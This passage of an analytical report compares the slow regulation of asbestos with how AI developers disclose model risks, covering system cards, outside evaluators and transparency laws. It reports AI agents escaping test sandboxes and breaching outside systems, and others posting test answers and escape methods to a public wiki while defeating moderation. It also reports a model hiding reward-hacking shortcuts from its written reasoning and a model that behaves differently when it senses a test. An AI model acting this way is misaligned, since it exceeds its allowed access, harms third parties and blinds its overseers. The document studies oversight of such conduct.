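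Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the ban by using information it already had to count the health benefits fully, but that its officials resisted doing so because they disliked putting a money value on lives. Many environmentalists concluded instead that no ban could survive a law that required EPA to weigh costs. Smith's opinion partly supports Rothschild, because several of his complaints concern calculations that EPA could have done. It is less clear that better calculations would have saved the ban on pipes or shingles.

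After the ruling, the ban applied only to a few products, including corrugated paper and flooring felt, and to any new uses of asbestos. EPA did not reissue the rest of the ban and did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section until Congress changed the law in 2016.

This was the longest delay in the American history of asbestos regulation, and manufactured doubt had little to do with it. The industry sued EPA in open court, which is a legitimate way to oppose a regulator, and made good use of real weaknesses in the agency's analysis. The result might have been different if EPA had calculated the effect of milder rules, or if Congress had written a different legal test.

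### The 2024 rule

The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) took effect on 28 May 2024. It bans the import and use of chrysotile for all the ongoing uses EPA had identified. Chrysotile was the only type of asbestos American companies were still known to import.

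By then there was little left to ban. American consumption of raw asbestos had fallen below 0.1% of its early-1970s peak. Only eight industrial plants were still known to use the raw fibre, in diaphragms for making chlorine and caustic soda, and other plants made two-thirds of the country's chlorine without asbestos. According to EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), imports of raw asbestos for the eight plants stopped immediately. Most of the plants have five years to convert, but a company converting three plants to a different technology has up to twelve years to finish the last one. The ban on asbestos brakes took effect within six months. One nuclear site may use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

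EPA valued the cancers the 2024 rule would prevent at about $6,000 a year, counting only those it could estimate. Converting the chlorine plants will cost around $3 billion, although companies would eventually have spent most of that anyway, and the new equipment uses less energy. Judged on cancer alone, the case for the rule is much weaker than the case for the one Smith rejected. EPA could issue it because Congress had changed the test, and perhaps also because so few companies still had a reason to fight.

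Some did fight the rule. In 2025 EPA, under the Trump administration, told the court that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering whether the rule went "beyond what is necessary" (The Independent, 2025). The agency dropped that plan in July after an outcry and said it would defend the rule (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*).

The case went to the Fifth Circuit again. Chemical industry groups argued that the ban went too far. A steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers, and health groups, firefighters and doctors wanted EPA to ban more types and uses. The doctors and scientists included Lemen and Landrigan, so their history of American regulation is by two participants in the case. Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* on 19 November because none of the groups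 had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls EPA's 2024 rule the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive an appeal. The rule remains in force at the end of 2026, but no court has ruled on whether EPA justified it properly, which could matter for later rules. In September the same court struck down EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026). The 2024 rule also leaves in place the asbestos already in American buildings.

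### The same science in other countries

Countries with access to the same published research banned asbestos decades apart, so evidence alone does not explain when governments acted.

| Country | Main steps | Stake in asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Crocidolite ban in 1973, near-total ban in 1982 | Imported its fibre |
| New Zealand | Ban on importing raw crocidolite and amosite in 1984, raw chrysotile in 1999 and asbestos products in 2016 | Mostly an importer |
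| Australia | Total ban at the end of 2003 | Former miner and a heavy user |
| Canada | General ban at the end of 2018 | A leading exporter until 2011 |
| United States | Most of the 1989 ban overturned in 1991, chrysotile ban in 2024 | A heavy user with some mines |

*The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* (Westerholm, Remaéus and Svartengren, 2017) traces the Swedish ban to January 1972, when a group of Communist members of parliament proposed prohibiting all asbestos. The members cited a review in the Swedish medical association's journal and an article by Selikoff, both of which any government could have read. Parliament rejected the motion because it was unclear what could replace asbestos in many products, but nearly everyone agreed that the safety rules needed a thorough review.

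The safety agency carried out the review with employers and trade unions, who agreed to replace asbestos products with alternatives. That agreement was the main reason imports fell rapidly in the first half of the 1970s. In September 1975 Anders Englund, a doctor advising the unions, reported clusters of mesothelioma among building workers and former employees of a locomotive factory. He had found them in Sweden's national cancer register, so he did not need an employer's files.

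Sweden's imports of raw asbestos fell 92%, from 16,700 tonnes in 1968 to 1,300 in 1978. The near-total ban, which allowed asbestos only with the agency's permission, began in July 1982, so most of the reduction came before the ban. Asbestos was hard to replace, since an early review identified roughly 3,000 uses for it, but Sweden allowed exceptions rather than waiting until every product had a substitute.

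Unlike Sweden, Canada had a large asbestos mining industry to protect. Whole towns in Quebec depended on the mines, and the province owned a considerable share in asbestos companies, so its government was partly regulating itself. When France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. As late as 2012, Quebec's government offered a $58 million loan to reopen a mine, but the next government cancelled the loan. Canada banned asbestos seven years after its last mines stopped operating.

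Mining explains only part of the delay. Australia's last asbestos mine closed in 1983, twenty years before the country banned asbestos. New Zealand had no export trade to defend but allowed imports of asbestos products until 2016. Both countries had stopped most uses before their bans, and governments may feel little urgency about banning something that few people buy. The dates in the table exaggerate how differently workers fared, because they are better evidence of when governments finished dealing with asbestos than of when they started.

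European countries also banned asbestos at different times, and not in the order in which they learned of the danger. Germany banned it in 1993 and France in 1997. Britain, which had been first to regulate the dust, banned crocidolite and amosite in 1985 but chrysotile only in 1999. That year the European Union ordered all its members to ban chrysotile by 2005.

### Half the century's asbestos

The historian Jock McCulloch has claimed that more than half of the asbestos used in the twentieth century was used after 1975. If so, most of it was used after researchers had published strong evidence on all three diseases, when companies could no longer have prevented its use by disclosing their old experiments.

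Production figures allow a rough check. The world had mined just under 5 million tonnes of asbestos by 1930, and it mined 5.09 million in 1975 alone. Westerholm and colleagues put annual output at 3.29 million tonnes in 1968, 4.60 million in 1973 and 5.82 million in 1978. If output grew at a steady rate from about 0.35 million tonnes in 1930 to the 1968 figure, the total up to 1975 is about 84 million tonnes. Output then averaged a little over 4 million tonnes a year through the 1980s and fell to about 2 million by 2000, which gives roughly 93 million tonnes for the last quarter of the century.

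On these figures, 53% of the fibre was mined after 1975, so McCulloch is probably right, though narrowly, that more than half was. The result depends on how output grew between 1930 and 1968. If it rose in a straight line, instead of slowly at first and faster later, the share after 1975 would be about 47%. "About half" is therefore safer than "more than half", though still remarkable.

The figure is worldwide, and much of the later use was in the Soviet Union and poorer countries. American consumption was already falling steeply.

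### Dividing the delay

The delay between the first evidence that asbestos causes cancer and a ban has three parts. The first, time lost to secrecy, runs from when someone had an important finding until comparable evidence was published. The second, time lost to dispute, runs from publication until the authorities accepted the evidence. The third runs from acceptance to the ban. Only the second and third count as regulatory lag.

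A generous starting date for the secrecy is 1943, when Gardner told Johns-Manville about the tumours in his mice. Doll published the first strong study of lung cancer in asbestos workers in 1955. A reasonable date for acceptance is 1975 in the United States, when OSHA declared asbestos a human carcinogen, and about 1972 in Sweden, when parliament agreed that the problem needed action.

| Part of the delay | United States | Sweden |
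|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1943–1955 (12 years) | 1943–1955 (12 years) |
| Dispute | 1955–1975 (20 years) | 1955–1972 (17 years) |
| After acceptance | 1975–2024 (49 years) | 1972–1982 (10 years) |
| Total | 81 years | 39 years |

Secrecy accounts for at most twelve years of the delay, because publishing Gardner's small experiment in 1943 would not have established what Doll did in 1955. At best, it would have led other laboratories to repeat the experiment and someone to count deaths among asbestos workers sooner. German researchers had already published similar results in mice, and only Germany acted on the evidence.

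The war would also have reduced the effect. American shipyards were using huge amounts of asbestos, and Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the US Maritime Commission, wrote that "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". A warning based on mice would hardly have stopped the work in 1943, although it might have changed what the shipyards did after 1945. A gain of perhaps five years seems more realistic than twelve.

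Secrecy may have caused more delay than this, because Gardner's mice had breathed chrysotile, which companies later defended as the safer fibre. If his result had been in print alongside the German one, that defence would have been harder to make, and the dispute might have been shorter. But secrecy about one experiment cannot explain the decades between Wagner's 1960 paper on mesothelioma and the bans.

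The industry's share of the delay is hardest to determine for the years of dispute. Until 1964 some of the doubt was honest, because the studies by Doll and Wagner had left gaps. After 1964 scientific doubt about asbestos as a whole was much weaker, but until 1971 the United States had no agency that could impose a general workplace limit. Sweden, which had no mines and a cooperative group of employers, still took seventeen years at this stage. The similarity suggests that most of the American delay before 1975 would have occurred even without an organised campaign. However, Swedish officials were reading the same disputed literature, so the campaign could have slowed both countries.

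After acceptance, Sweden took ten years to reach a near-total ban and the United States took 49. The documented effects of American lobbying in that period include most of the eleven-year delay between the 1975 proposal and the 1986 limit, although the Supreme Court's benzene ruling and an unsympathetic administration also contributed. Those eleven years include the two at the budget office. The industry shares responsibility with EPA, the court and Congress for the 25 years between the 1991 judgment and the 2016 amendments.

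That would make the industry mainly responsible for about 11 of the 69 years between publication and the ban, and partly responsible for another 25. It may also have caused up to 12 years of delay before the lag began. These numbers are a judgement, and blaming the campaign for more of the dispute over chrysotile would raise them. Lemen and Landrigan go much further, attributing the lack of an American ban chiefly to the industry's power and its manufacture of doubt. The record supports them well on the defeated proposal of 1975 and the blocked drafts of 1984, but less well on the 1991 judgment, which depended on costs and substitutes.

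Some years of delay also did far more harm than others, which a count of years doesn't show. The United States used over 700,000 tons of asbestos a year in the 1960s and 1970s, but only 14,600 tons in 2000. A year's delay around 1970 therefore put as much asbestos into use as 48 years of delay at the 2000 rate. Measured this way, the long wait after 1991 did much less harm than its length suggests. The most harmful part of the delay was between 1955 and the late 1970s, when consumption was highest and the industry was paying for research on chrysotile, monitoring medical conferences and lobbying against a stricter limit.

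## What do AI developers report about risk, and who can check it?

In 1943 Johns-Manville could stay silent about Gardner's mice because the sponsors owned the results and no law required disclosure. AI developers publish far more about their products. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Some findings are unflattering. For example, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and in rare cases it worked around safety controls while Anthropic's staff were using it. But Anthropic makes most of the decisions that turn a test result into a claim about risk.

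### From a biology test to a published claim

One of the card's most important claims is that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

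| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Defining the threshold | Anthropic, in its safety framework |
| Designing the tests | Anthropic, with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics for two automated tests and Frontier Design Group for a planning exercise |
| Running the model in the automated tests | Anthropic |
| Grading | Dyno for its two tests, independent experts for the planning exercise |
| Setting the pass marks | Anthropic |
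| Deciding whether the model crossed the threshold | Anthropic |
| Deciding what to publish | Anthropic |

In Dyno's first test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one pass mark at the 75th percentile of their results and another at the best result. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat the first mark in both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts predicted better than the best human. The model also passed Dyno's second test, which involves a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

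Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that failed them would have looked safely below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed, but that result alone was not enough for Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed.

The decision depended instead on human experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave unrealistic technical estimates.

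The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, this suggests that the model was closer to the threshold than the expert ratings imply, though an exercise with five teams and one crop disease can't show much more than that.

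Anthropic was probably right that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it restricted the model's help with biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. But Anthropic does not say in the card what result would have changed its decision. The experts also mostly used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

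### Why an honest report can mislead

Tests of AI models can give a wrong answer without anyone lying, as the wartime survey of American shipyards did.

Developers can't let people build a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use proxies, tasks that stand in for the real danger. One proxy in the Mythos 5.1 card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. The model met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, but this result could overstate or understate the danger. Anthropic warns that the scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not, and the company plans to drop the test.

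Another test measured whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the targets were simulated people and because models now score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people before it ran the test. A low score from the same simulation would presumably have counted as reassuring.

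Some thresholds are also vague enough that two careful people could apply them differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is causing a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. In the September card, Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it did not cross the threshold.

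Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, rejects that decision but agrees with the one on biology. He argues that all these decisions ultimately depend on intuition, and that most have still been good. If Anthropic applied the same test as in September, it can point out that 1.9 is less than 2 and that one estimate does not prove a sustained change. But the uncertainty range of METR's estimate extends well above 2, so the evidence fit either answer.

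Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. Anthropic looks for this partly by examining a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and makes a choice because of that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of test conversations for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't show how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and the post objects that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of that change. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

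Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Readers who saw only the first version missed this caveat, which affects how much weight the good results deserve.

### Google's accidental experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. This works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

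Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

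Together, these figures give a rough idea of what someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. The reader would have seen a modest improvement even though the total had grown by about a quarter. This is only an illustration, because the 26% refers to suspicious features rather than shortcuts.

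In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The finding suggests that other developers, too, can unknowingly damage their own evidence. Anthropic also reports in its card that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

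### What outside evaluators can see

For the CB-2 decision, Dyno graded sequences and the experts rated attack plans, but the Mythos 5.1 card includes no outside assessment of whether the evidence as a whole supported Anthropic's conclusion.

METR (2026) did give an outside view of the same model's ability to speed up AI research. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one Anthropic employee, and had access to the model, including its reasoning, for ten business days. METR was not paid. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. Anthropic described the findings as consistent with its own assessment.

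That is weaker support than it may sound. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, METR (2026) said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Short tests may also fail to find a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

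Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports that cover all its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, used evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

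Access then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

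METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than the earlier summaries, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk without that evidence, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

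This right is an important difference from the Saranac agreement, because readers of the 1951 paper could not tell that it omitted the mouse tumours. METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they cannot judge it.

The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

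The criticism about METR's ties is fair, but METR was willing to publish how much was redacted, which suggests that those ties have not made it merely compliant. The criticism that it lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away. METR also cannot evaluate other developers in this way unless they let it in.

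### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier developers to publish information about catastrophic risk. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

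Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, and the company decides what to say about them. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by reporting that there was none.

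Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, a protection the Saranac slides did not have. An investigator could later use that version to compare what a company published with what it knew.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. This is important because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The public does not see the summaries, since the law exempts them from public records requests.

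Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its isolated environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it, though SB 53 probably did not require the disclosure.

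A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can seek it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers and far less for the leading companies. Damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

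SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exception, developers might publish as little as possible in case later evidence proved them wrong. But the exception would also make a case like Gardner's mice hard to prove, because there were both scientific and commercial reasons for leaving the result out. To show that a similar omission at an AI company was misleading and not in good faith, California would probably need the company's internal messages as well as its test results.

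The European Union's AI Act goes further in several respects. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Every provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

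A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. Developers who follow it send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, arrange independent outside evaluation. They also submit a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators receive much more information than the public does, so the European rules may improve official oversight without making it easier for independent scientists to check a developer's claims.

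New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

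### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their most important models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

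The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies that disclosed little. The wide range of scores is more informative. IBM scored 95, so a company can probably disclose most of this information and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets to protect.

The index rewards a company for disclosing information, whether or not it is correct. A developer could score well by describing a poor test in detail. The 2025 scores also predate SB 53, so they cannot show whether the law has made companies more open.

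## Have AI developers withheld, delayed or shaped evidence of risk?

A transparency score measures what a company publishes, so it cannot reveal findings the company withheld. The public has learned about such findings at AI companies mostly from journalists, former employees and outside researchers, whose evidence varies widely in quality. An internal document or a company's own admission is hard to dispute. Readers can weigh the motives of a named witness, but not those of an anonymous source. In some cases, people agree on the facts but disagree about what a published rule means.

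### Seventeen thousand posts on a German wiki

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 24 May some of them began writing to DSEwiki, a rarely edited German site for software developers that was open for anyone to edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a report by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit. The agents made about 17,000 posts, sharing answers to test questions and ways to escape the isolated environments in which OpenAI was running them. When a moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages, the agents created backups. On 21 June someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the edits stopped the next day.

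OpenAI did not publicly mention the wiki for nearly eleven weeks. In July it disclosed a more serious incident, in which its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nightingale's researchers found the wiki posts in late August, and the story came out on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

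Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) relies on anonymous sources for the charge of concealment. Two said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four said that investigators who wanted to look more widely met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. It did not address resistance from other colleagues or say when it learned of the incident.

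OpenAI's fuller explanation was that it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" for publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach, so it went through a different process. The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had already reported similar behaviour in published research on its internal coding agents. But these agents spent a month writing to someone else's website while a moderator tried to clean up after them.

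In August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that Casar's colleague Pat Ryan said he and Casar had asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. If OpenAI's staff understood in June what they were looking at, the company withheld a relevant answer when asked directly, which is worse than failing to volunteer it.

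The evidence is stronger on some points than on others. OpenAI admits that its agents did this and that it did not tell the public. The network records show that someone at OpenAI looked at the wiki on 21 June, and the sudden end of the edits suggests that someone acted, but neither shows how senior that person was or what they concluded. The only evidence about motive comes from the anonymous sources. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter of 9 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It cites the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew about the German site by June, and includes questions about when the company learned that its agents might have used other sites and why it did not disclose those incidents. The letter also repeats, second-hand, an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

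OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. If it came before 4 September, a regulator knew about the incident while Congress and the public did not. It is unclear whether European rules required the report. Nolan writes that the AI Act may have, while Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code do not cover this kind of event. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, says no US transparency law covered it either.

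### A review of one week

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days in the company's offices.

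Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that outside evaluators depend on the company for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

In a follow-up letter, Casar noted that METR had listed as an open question whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. The wiki posts suggest that it was, and people on OpenAI's network had visited the wiki two months before METR published its findings in late August. A narrow scope is not improper in itself, since every audit has limits, and OpenAI can say that the wiki did not belong in a report about Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the week to hide anything. But readers were likely to treat the review as evidence of how OpenAI's agents behave in general, and its scope was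 too narrow to show that.

### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and declined to comment. According to the sources, his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of the *Wired* article.

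Two outlets that relied on *Wired* repeated the claim in stronger terms. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* changed "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm" and presented the tension as something that had already happened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Cunningham wrote that the team was pretty much OpenAI's advocacy arm.

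OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the clearest statement of the company's position in a memo he sent soon after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also had to "build solutions", because it was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it also gives a researcher with a gloomy forecast about jobs a reason to hold it back until somebody has a remedy.

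Two other facts make the allegation more believable. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief economist, who runs the research, answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran political adviser. The team's recent publications were favourable to AI, including an estimate that it could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Favourable results may still be correct, and a company that sells AI will naturally study how people benefit from it.

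Miles Brundage is the only named witness to complain about limits on publishing. He was OpenAI's head of policy research before he worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He blamed the company's prominence, which is not a claim that it hid bad news. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which had worked on preparing for highly capable AI, and moving its economic researchers elsewhere. Unnamed sources in the article also said that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its launch. If so, OpenAI had less evidence to publish because it allowed little time to collect it.

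None of these accounts identifies an economic finding that OpenAI refused to release. Without one, nobody can tell whether the company suppressed a sound result, rejected a weak paper or asked its economists to study something else. The minutes of the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, by comparison, record that its members agreed to take charge of research so that others would not.

### What departing employees had to sign

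Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When journalists exposed the terms that May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should never have been in its documents.

In July, whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal because they could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators (Press Herald, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley then asked OpenAI to show that it was not silencing staff. A spokesperson replied that the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that in May it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees.

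The evidence here is stronger than in most of the cases against OpenAI, because the company acknowledged the terms and withdrew them. The complaint alone does not settle whether the terms broke the law. No one knows of a particular safety finding that the agreements kept hidden, although people who obeyed them would not have disclosed one. The terms resemble Johns-Manville's 1933 settlement, which barred the workers' lawyer from bringing more cases, in that both bought people's silence without specifying what they might have disclosed.

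### The meaning of "in conjunction with"

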